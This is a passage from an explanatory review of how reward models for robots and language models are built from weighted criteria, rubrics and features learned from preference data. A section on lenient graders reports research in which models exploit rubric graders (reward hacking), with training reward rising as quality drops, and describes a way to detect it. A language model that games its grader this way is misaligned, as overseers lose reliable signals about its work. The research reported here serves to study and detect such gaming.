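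Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. In the cup example, an owner with weights (2, 1) and a β of 1 will pick A over B by mistake 29% of the time. If the robot uses the correct β, one such mistake makes the wrong weights, (1, 2), twice as likely as the right ones. If it uses a β of 5, the same mistake makes them 74 times as likely. Underestimating β only makes the robot learn more slowly from good answers. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

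The rationality parameter, β, also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the most information when people were highly rational, but comparisons gave more when people were noisy, even if β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A noisy person giving a demonstration can pick any of a huge number of routes, many of which reveal little, whereas the robot can leave those routes out of a comparison.

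The effect appears even with three routes. If the owner demonstrates a route chosen from A, B and C with β at 1, the robot gains about 0.04 bits, less than the 0.06 it would get from asking "A or B?". The two candidate owners are almost equally likely to demonstrate C, so a demonstration of C gives the robot almost no information about the weights.

This limits the usual advice to begin with demonstrations. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues covers only the order of a fixed set of requests, and a robot that chooses its own questions might do better to skip demonstrations. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. A robot that assumed β was 1 for all three chose its questions badly, and choosing them with the correct values made a particularly large difference.

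Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each reward, the researchers estimated β from the data for the other four. The estimates improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Because the study had only seven participants and used controls designed to cause errors, it shows that the effect can occur with real people, but not how large it would be in a home.

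Calibration also takes up the owner's time, because they have to teach the robot a preference that isn't theirs before teaching it their own. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate β and the reward together from ordinary answers, but consistent choices and strong preferences look alike in that data. Their calculations also leave out the time and effort each request takes. They studied only demonstrations, comparisons and stops, so the 90% accuracy assumed for the feature question in the cup example is still a guess. If the owner were right only 60% of the time and the robot still assumed 90%, four in ten answers would make it confident in the wrong weights.

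## Language-model rewards built from named criteria

A robot can measure how close a cup is to a laptop, but a person or another model has to judge each named quality of a written answer before a reward can combine them. The combination is often the same weighted sum as in the cup example, with qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and length in place of closeness and height.

### Scoring one answer

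In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21,362 answers on five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. In an example from the instructions for annotators, the prompt gives a short paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is just "No", and the other is a full sentence with the same meaning.

A reward model trained on such ratings reads a prompt and an answer and outputs five numbers, one for each attribute. A fixed set of weights turns them into a total. If the model's outputs matched the ratings in the instructions, the two answers would score as follows:

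| Attribute | Weight | "No": rating | "No": points | Sentence: rating | Sentence: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 2.60 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.80 |
| Total | | | 7.60 | | 6.70 |

The one-word answer scores 0.9 higher, mostly because of the penalty on verbosity. If a developer changed that weight from −0.4 to 0.1 and changed nothing else, the full sentence would total 7.7 and rank higher. The ranking flips when the weight rises above 0.05.

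Wang, Dong and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the ones that worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, not by using anyone's stated priorities. They also used RewardBench to report the model's accuracy, so the reported figure is probably a little too high. When they used the reward to train language models, they kept only the weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which removed the penalty on long answers.

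### What annotators had to do

Comparing two long answers is hard when each has different faults. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead asked annotators to highlight text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, highlight claims that were wrong or that the source passages didn't support, and note any missing information. The researchers trained one reward model for each of these three types of error. The relevance model scored each part of a sentence, the factual model scored each sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer. The researchers weighted these scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

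Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, roughly as long as comparing four answers to the same question in pairs. Annotators also agreed with each other more about specific errors than about which answer was better. The reward model for completeness picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while a reward model trained on overall preferences predicted those preferences 57.2% of the time. Annotators then compared answers from language models trained on the two kinds of reward. They rated the answers from fine-grained training better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a modest gain, though over a model trained directly on overall preferences.

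Changing the weights changed the model's behaviour. Cutting the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers about 46% longer. As measured by the reward models, the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of sentence parts without relevance errors fell from 64% to 43%.

*HelpSteer* (2023) had about 200 annotators in the United States rate answers on five attributes instead of highlighting errors. *HelpSteer2* kept the attributes, raised the number of annotators to about 1,000 and had at least three of them rate each answer. Agreement on helpfulness was at first 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It reached 0.79 after Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the instructions, removed unreliable annotators and discarded about half of the annotations. Agreement on coherence was still only 0.43.

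This effort seems to have mattered more than the use of named attributes. With the same base model, a reward model trained on *HelpSteer2* was 88.8% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for one trained on the original *HelpSteer*. Models trained on two older preference datasets scored 73.9% and 79.1%, so the original *HelpSteer* attribute ratings did worse than both, though the datasets also differed in their prompts and answers. The five attributes also overlap. Ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, which makes it hard to tell from people's choices how much weight each deserves.

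Annotators later also chose between the paired answers and wrote their reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that 90.1% of these explanations mentioned qualities close to the five attributes, while only 5.9% mentioned style. It attributes this to annotators following the instruction to focus on substance. That may be right, but annotators may not know what swayed them, like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings.

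### Weights that depend on the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model that can weight criteria differently for each prompt. For example, safety should count heavily when someone asks about mixing household chemicals and hardly at all when someone asks for help with algebra. ArmoRM first predicts ratings on 19 objectives taken from eight datasets. A small network then uses the prompt to give each objective a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to 1.

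Suppose only helpfulness and safety matter. A refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, while a detailed answer scores 0.9 and 0.1. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, the detailed answer gets a total of 0.74 and the refusal 0.36. If the prompt leads the network to swap the weights, the refusal gets 0.84 and the detailed answer 0.26. The network learns its weights from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model, while the part that predicts the ratings stays fixed.

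Most of the 19 ratings tended to be higher for longer answers. With no negative weights available, ArmoRM can't penalise length as *HelpSteer2* does, so it corrects each rating first:

adjusted rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating

The researchers chose a λ for each objective so that the adjusted ratings were uncorrelated with verbosity in a reference dataset. This removes the bias on average, but it may remain for some kinds of prompt.

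ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model it was built from and 89.3 for a *HelpSteer2* reward model about 40 times its size. But ArmoRM had further training on ratings and comparisons, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from naming the objectives.

By this point, language models were already doing much of the rating. ArmoRM's largest dataset contained 240,000 examples rated by GPT-4, while *HelpSteer* contributed 35,000 rated by people. Helpfulness appears twice among the 19 objectives because the two sets of raters followed different instructions. Attribute ratings are costly, as Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, and some researchers now look for a reward's components in plain comparisons instead.

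### Criteria written for each prompt

A general rating for correctness doesn't specify which facts a good answer to a particular question needs. A rubric does, because it lists criteria for one prompt, usually with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write each rubric after reading a reference answer. The model labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether an answer met each criterion:

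reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that full correction would take 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. Suppose one answer applies the formula correctly (1.0), uses the patient's test results properly (0.7) and then recommends all 780 milliequivalents. Its reward is 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32. Another answer that only recommends about 150 milliequivalents meets one essential criterion and earns 1.0 / 5.3 = 0.19, so the dangerous answer gets a higher reward.

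An answer that met all seven criteria would beat both. But training compares a language model's imperfect attempts, 16 per prompt in this case, so how flawed answers rank against each other matters too.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up separate judgements. It improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test, compared with asking for a score without a rubric. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on rubrics, so the gain on the science test is more independent evidence.

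A smaller experiment helps to explain where the gain came from. These are scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts:

| What the judge had when scoring | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

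Gunjal and colleagues got about two-thirds of the total improvement just by showing the judge a reference answer. Physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer. The importance labels contributed little, since removing them in another test raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to ordinary requests. The researchers collected answers of varying quality to 130,000 prompts, then had a language model list the ways an answer could fail and rate the importance of each from 0 to 100. The same model graded new answers on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. For requirements such as using a certain letter at least three times, the model also wrote a small program to check the answer exactly.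 The researchers used the weighted average of all these scores to choose which of two answers the language model should learn from.

| Source of the reward | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from the same judge | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork, a monolithic reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
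| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first two benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two test general helpfulness. The checklist clearly beat a single score from the same judge on all four. But the paper's title is too strong, because Skywork did slightly better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Checklists were also worse than both reward models at picking the better answer on RewardBench's safety questions, with 71.4% accuracy against more than 90%.

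### Where people are still involved

| Method | Who chose the criteria | Who judged the training answers | Where the weights came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Researchers | Annotators | Researchers |
| *HelpSteer2* | Researchers | Annotators | Search on a benchmark |
| ArmoRM | Creators of the datasets | Annotators and GPT-4 | Learned from comparisons |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | A language model | A language model | Labels from a language model |
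| Checklists | A language model | A language model and programs | A language model |

In the first three methods, a trained reward model extends these judgements to new answers. With rubrics and checklists, a general-purpose language model usually does all the grading, and people mainly supply the prompts and some of the reference answers. Rubrics written without reference answers scored about four points lower in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, but stronger language models wrote some of the references, so this difference doesn't purely measure what people contribute. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from subject-matter experts to guide the rubrics.

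None of this captures what a particular person wants. A checklist comes from the wording of a request, so it can include a preference for short answers only if the person mentioned it or the model guessed it.

### Graders that give credit too easily

Training a language model to maximise a grader's score also rewards it for any mistakes the grader makes in its favour. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the language model had newly received credit for.

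With the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the new credit in medicine early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the rejected share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not increase. Results on HealthBench were similar. After step 200, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement while its training reward kept rising.

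Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the answer met only part of the criterion. In the second, the grader assumed something the answer had not stated. In the third, the grader accepted a statement that was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. The first mistake could occur with the bicarbonate rubric, because one criterion requires the answer to show the calculation and then give the reduced dose. A lenient grader might credit the dangerous answer for the calculation alone, raising its reward from 0.32 to 0.45.

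A better grader is one remedy, but it costs more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They put the rubric in the prompt, let the language model write answers, and checked how probable the same model would find those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. In all four main experiments, it came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak grader, the training reward did not show when the panel's score had peaked. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem by deliberately giving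 a grader known biases to identify when a model starts to exploit them.

### What the criteria leave out

Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria it receives. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the language model copied long stretches of the source passages. It answered directly but made things up when they removed the factual reward instead.

Rubrics can have the same weakness even when no one has removed anything from them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the language model before and after training with the stronger grader on medical questions. The panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% when judging without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall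 quality.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. *HelpSteer2* had a rating for verbosity, which most prompt-specific criteria don't cover. The evidence is limited because the panel consisted of models rather than people, each experiment ran only once, and nobody has shown that changing the balance of criteria would fix the problem.

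Gunjal and colleagues found that adding negative criteria, which they call pitfall criteria, made no difference to the final score. They suspect that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes will matter. One broad criterion may work better. In early tests by Viswanathan and colleagues, language models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly and leave out unnecessary information.

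Several methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the language model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. Leaving out criteria needs no extra grading, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. When a program can check the answer to a question, developers can also combine that check with a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites research in which the combination worked better than either alone.

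Monolithic rewards also have this problem. *RubricArmor* cites research by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which training too hard on a learned reward model eventually made answers worse. With named criteria, a developer can at least find out which ones the language model is exploiting.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose three answers score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) for correctness and clarity. A reader might well prefer the third, since the first is unreadable and the second is wrong. But whatever the weights, the third answer's weighted total is halfway between the other two, so it can never score higher than both. A weighted sum also cannot make one criterion a condition for the rest. In the bicarbonate example, raising the weight on the safe dose above 1.7 would put those two answers in the right order, but an unsafe answer that met enough other criteria could still score higher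 than a safe one.

ArmoRM's changing weights solve only part of this, because they depend on the prompt and not on the answer. All the answers to one question are still scored with the same weighted sum. A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one score can treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying, which may be one reason this approach worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. They acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret. With a single score, a developer can still read the criteria but can't tell how much each one affected it.

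## Language-model rewards whose features are found in preference data

Rubrics and attribute ratings require a person or a model to specify in advance which features matter. Most preference data contains only a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. Several methods try to recover the features from these comparisons alone.

The last step of an ordinary reward model is already a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, the network's internal description of the prompt and answer. A small model such as Gemma 2B uses 2,048 of these numbers, and a person usually can't say what any single one means. These methods aim to replace them with features that a person could recognise, or at least with ones that are easy to reweight.

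### Directions in which answers differ

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for features in the differences between chosen and rejected answers. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction serves as a reward head, a set of weights that turns an embedding into a score.

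Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and four comparisons give differences of (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The differences have nine times as much variance along the direction (1, 1) as along (1, −1), so the first head adds the two numbers. But one person chose the answer with the higher total and another chose the answer with the lower total, so the head captures how the answers differ, but it's unclear whether a high score is good. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the sign of each direction is arbitrary and that the link between these directions and human preferences is only approximate.

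To fit a new preference, they take a few example comparisons and give more weight to the heads that predict them well:

weight of a head = exp(−its loss on the examples) / sum over all heads of exp(−loss)

Two heads with losses of 0.3 and 1.1 would get weights of 0.69 and 0.31.

One head picked the more humorous answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary single-head reward model. However, that head was the best of 100 on the same examples used to score it, and the test sets for some attributes had only about 80 examples, so a few high scores could be luck. In a fairer test, which set the weights using five examples of each of five attributes, average accuracy rose from 71% with a single head to 90%. But 100 random heads reached 85% with the same procedure, so about 70% of the improvement came from having many different heads to reweight. With a larger model, the better of two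 kinds of random head gave only about a third of the improvement.

Luo and colleagues did not examine what each head means. They know which heads do well on humour, but a head can do so without measuring humour.

### A few active features at a time

A principal component is hard to describe because it usually draws on every number in the embedding. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a list of features, only a few of which are nonzero for any one text. An encoder computes the features and keeps only the largest few, and a decoder uses them to approximate the original embedding. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the approximation. Researchers hope that using so few features for each text will make each feature represent a single recognisable thing.

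Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used this idea to build a reward model called SARM. They trained an autoencoder on the internal states of a Llama 3 model, taken halfway through its layers, as it processed 50 million passages of general web text. For the larger of their two base models, the autoencoder had 65,536 features, of which 192 could be active at once. They then removed the upper half of the language model, froze the encoder and learned one weight per feature from 80,000 comparisons, so the reward is a weighted sum of the active features.

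Finally, GPT-4o named the features based on texts that activated them. A feature named "Calculations and programming" had a positive weight, and another named "Harmful actions and advice" had a negative weight.

A developer can change one of these weights without affecting answers in which the feature is inactive. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant, scores rose for safe answers to safety questions and barely changed for all other answers. They did not report whether the model then ranked more pairs correctly.

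SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, and 68.4 when a random layer of the same size replaced its trained encoder. The best conventional reward model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison scored 72.5, so they conclude that interpretability did not reduce quality. However, Wang and colleagues later found, in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, that SARM predicted 75.7% of choices in a general preference dataset, compared with 83.5% for a single-head reward model. Part of this gap may arise because the single-head model started from an existing reward model.

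### What annotators reward

SARM's autoencoder learns from web text, so many of its features may have nothing to do with why people prefer one answer to another. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, train theirs on the preference data itself. Their method, WIMHF, has three steps:

1. Subtract one answer's embedding from the other's for every pair, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has only 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair.
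2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is especially strong, and ask it to describe the difference. A second model then reads up to 300 other pairs and decides which answer fits the description better. The correlation between these judgements and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Descriptions without a statistically significant correlation are left out of the analysis.
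3. Use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The first two steps don't use people's choices. They show which preferences a dataset could reveal. For example, if both answers in every pair had the same tone, nobody could learn which tone people prefer. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and they differ mostly in style and in whether they engage with the question. The answers in Community Alignment differ more in content, and came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values.

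Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
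| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 |

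Preferences sometimes conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on several datasets at once, and a single reward can't represent such a conflict well.

Some of the results point to problems in the data. The refusals that LMArena users voted against were often correct responses to toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the relabeled data scored 46.2% on RewardBench 2's safety questions, up from 8.9% with the original labels, where guessing would give 25%. Its other scores did not fall significantly.

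The features are only correlated with people's choices and may not be the reasons for them. Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the −34 for sustainability and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on this data might still penalise an answer about sustainability when someone has asked for one.

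The list of features is also incomplete. WIMHF's features predicted choices with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for an opaque reward model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Text embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is correct, which is one reason WIMHF leaves out maths and coding. WIMHF is therefore unlikely to find correctness, the attribute that *HelpSteer2* weighted most heavily.

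Some evidence suggests that the features match people's own reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF did not use these explanations. A language model rated 60% of them as matching at least one of the pair's four active features, and 33% as matching at least one of four inactive features.

### Experts and a router

WIMHF gives each feature one weight for a whole dataset, although people may want different things from a recipe and from legal advice. A mixture-of-experts reward model has several reward heads, called experts, and a router, a small network that uses the prompt to set how much each expert counts:

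reward = sum over experts of router weight × expert's score

ArmoRM's weights change in the same way, but its heads predict named ratings. In the models Wang and colleagues studied, both the experts and the router learn from comparisons alone. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices, where the probability of each choice is the average of the experts' Bradley-Terry probabilities, weighted by the router.

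This objective doesn't require the experts to differ. With ordinary training, the router gave all of them nearly equal weight on every prompt, and their scores were strongly correlated. Wang and colleagues kept the architecture and data the same and added three terms to the loss:

full loss = comparison loss + λ₁ × spread per prompt − λ₂ × spread overall + λ₃ × correlation between experts

Both spreads are entropies, scaled so that 1 means equal use of all the experts and 0 means use of only one. Suppose there are two experts and two prompts. If the router splits each prompt evenly between the experts, both spreads are 1. If it sends both prompts to the first expert, both spreads are 0. If it sends each prompt to a different expert, the spread per prompt is 0 and the overall spread is 1. The first two terms reward this combination. The last term penalises experts that give similar score gaps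 to the same pairs of answers. It matters because a router can divide the prompts between experts that are practically identical.

The main test used questions and answers from Reddit, which Wang and colleagues grouped into academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They trained five experts without revealing these categories. Afterwards they labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts that gave it the most weight. An expert's purity is the share of its 50 top test prompts that belong to that category. These are averages over three runs:

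| | Ordinary training | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Categories with at least one expert | 67% | 100% |
| Expert's lead over the average expert in its own category | −0.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Correlation between experts | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on new comparisons | 72.9% | 70.2% |

About 41% of the test prompts were academic, so an expert given random prompts could reach 41% purity if it was labelled "academic". The 2.7-point loss of accuracy leaves the model slightly below a single-head reward, at 70.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the router, which often failed to give the best expert the most weight on academic and professional questions. On a larger and more varied dataset, accuracy fell by only one point.

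Purity is noisy and can mislead on its own, so it makes sense to read it together with the experts' lead in their own categories. In a separate single run without any of the added terms, purity was 74.4%, well above the three-run average of 60.8%. The highest purity in that set of experiments, 92%, came from a model that sent nearly all prompts to one expert, and the experts' lead in that model was only 1.4 points.

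Purity also describes only the questions an expert handles. A pure cooking expert handles cooking questions, but its label doesn't show whether it favours short recipes or detailed ones. The router's only input is the prompt, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, their interpretations describe subject areas and tasks rather than how an expert judges an answer. On the larger dataset, a language model gave the experts names such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". In the cup example, this would be like knowing that a robot uses one set of weights in the kitchen and another in the study, without knowing what the weights are.

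Separate experts were nevertheless useful for learning new preferences. Wang and colleagues took models with 20 experts and updated only the router, using 50 examples of a preference that had no label in the training data, such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy across seven such preferences rose by 25.8 points to 72.1% with the added terms, and by 9.6 points to 53.5% without them. Even five examples gave a gain of about 14 points.

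The size of this advantage depended on the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on LMArena instead, the gains were 21.8 and 16.4 points, and a simpler method that reweights an ensemble of reward models was slightly more accurate than either. The experts' names also showed little about what had changed. After the model adapted to favour innovative answers, the expert for questions with "a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise" gained the most weight.

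### Learning only one person's weights

A person has several preferences, and may want humour in some answers, brevity in most and lists in none. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same features for everyone but weight them differently for each person.

The training data consists of ordinary comparisons, each labeled with an anonymous ID for the person who made the choice. Training fits a neural network that computes features shared by everyone, along with a set of weights for each person. For a new person, the features stay fixed and logistic regression finds the weights from a few of that person's comparisons.

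The IDs matter because disagreement can hide a feature. If half of the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, length seems irrelevant in the pooled data. With IDs, the model can learn a length feature and give it a positive weight for some people and a negative one for others. In the experiments, reweighting features learned without IDs was no better than using one reward for everyone.

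Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the number of people affects the error. With many annotators, the gap between a model's error in training and its error across the population has a bound roughly proportional to

√((variation within a person / comparisons per person + variation between people) / number of people)

Asking the same people more questions shrinks only the first part. Suppose the variation is 0.1 within a person and 0.05 between people, and the budget covers 10,000 comparisons. The bound is more than five times smaller with one comparison from each of 10,000 people than with 100 from each of 100 people. In practice, the model needs several answers from the same person to learn which preferences go together, so one comparison each is probably too few.

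Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 simple properties, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. The model learned 32 features of its own without being given these properties. With ten comparisons from a new simulated person, it correctly predicted about 70% of that person's other choices, and 30 comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

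These simulated people suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums. In a more realistic test that used existing reward models in place of people, the method matched or beat a single shared reward in most cases. Barreto and colleagues did not test it on individual people.

Movva and colleagues tested personalisation on a smaller scale, with one feature. In Community Alignment, annotators differed most on whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points. Most people disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Learning each person's weight for this feature from 16 conversations improved predictions by about one percentage point, which is a small gain, though it came from a single weight. Because the feature has a name, a developer could personalise formatting but not political content. This would be much harder with Barreto and colleagues' unnamed features.

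### Names that come afterwards

*HelpSteer2* needed people to rate answers, while all of these methods can use existing comparisons. But researchers lose control over what the features mean. *HelpSteer2*'s instructions defined correctness before annotators rated it, whereas researchers can name a discovered feature only by guessing what its values measure.

Some of the guesses look poor. The texts that activated SARM's "Ethical considerations" feature include a warning about sharing sensitive information, but also an offer to answer further questions. Those for "Derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and move often. *SparseRM* (2025) takes its feature names from an existing public catalogue. For a task about truthfulness, four of its ten most prominent features had names related to judging whether a statement is correct, including "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". The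 other six were not directly related.

On the same dataset, Wang and colleagues measured an average name fidelity of 0.38 for their experts trained with the added terms, 0.29 for those with ordinary training, 0.21 for WIMHF and 0.09 for SARM, where 1 is a perfect match. They were testing their own method, and the subject of a question is probably easier to name than a quality of an answer. One of their experts, named for software and IT advice, had a fidelity of −0.19, so it tended to get less weight on prompts that fitted its name. Yet it was 19 points more accurate than the average expert on the prompts it did handle. A feature can therefore be useful while its name is wrong, and a developer who adjusted its weight because of its name could change the reward in unexpected ways.

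Barreto and colleagues suggest adding agreed measures, such as safety and factual accuracy, alongside the learned features. These measures would have reliable names, but their weights might still be unreliable because a learned feature can partly cancel out a named one. This happened with heading in Katz and colleagues' driving study.

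## Testing whether people can understand a structured reward

A reward with named parts looks easier to check than one opaque score, but the names can be wrong, as they were for some of the features found in preference data. When researchers call a reward interpretable, they may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | What a test would look like for the cup robot |
|---|---|
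| The parts have names | Someone can describe each part in words, such as "closeness to the laptop" |
| The names match what the parts compute | Moving the laptop changes that part's value, and moving a lamp doesn't |
| People can predict behaviour from the parts | People who have seen the weights guess the robot's route more often than people who haven't |
| People can find and fix errors using the parts | People locate a fault in the reward, and their repair improves the robot's routes |

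Evidence that people understand one thing about a reward often doesn't show that they understand another. For example, a robot's owner might know that the laptop feature counts twice as much as the height feature and still be unable to predict which way a seven-jointed arm will swing.

### A reward designed to be read

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, wanted a reward that people could read directly, instead of a neural network that someone has to explain afterwards. Their reward is a tree of yes-or-no tests on the current state and action, such as "Is the cup within 30 centimetres of the laptop?" The answers lead to one of a small number of regions, each with its own reward per time step:

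reward of a trajectory = sum over regions of (steps spent in the region × reward of the region)

This is still a linear reward. Its features are the numbers of steps spent in each region, and the learner chooses the regions itself.

The learner first gives every trajectory a total score that fits people's comparisons as well as possible. The comparisons don't show which steps earned that score, so the learner divides it evenly among them. A region's reward is the average of the shares given to all the steps inside it.

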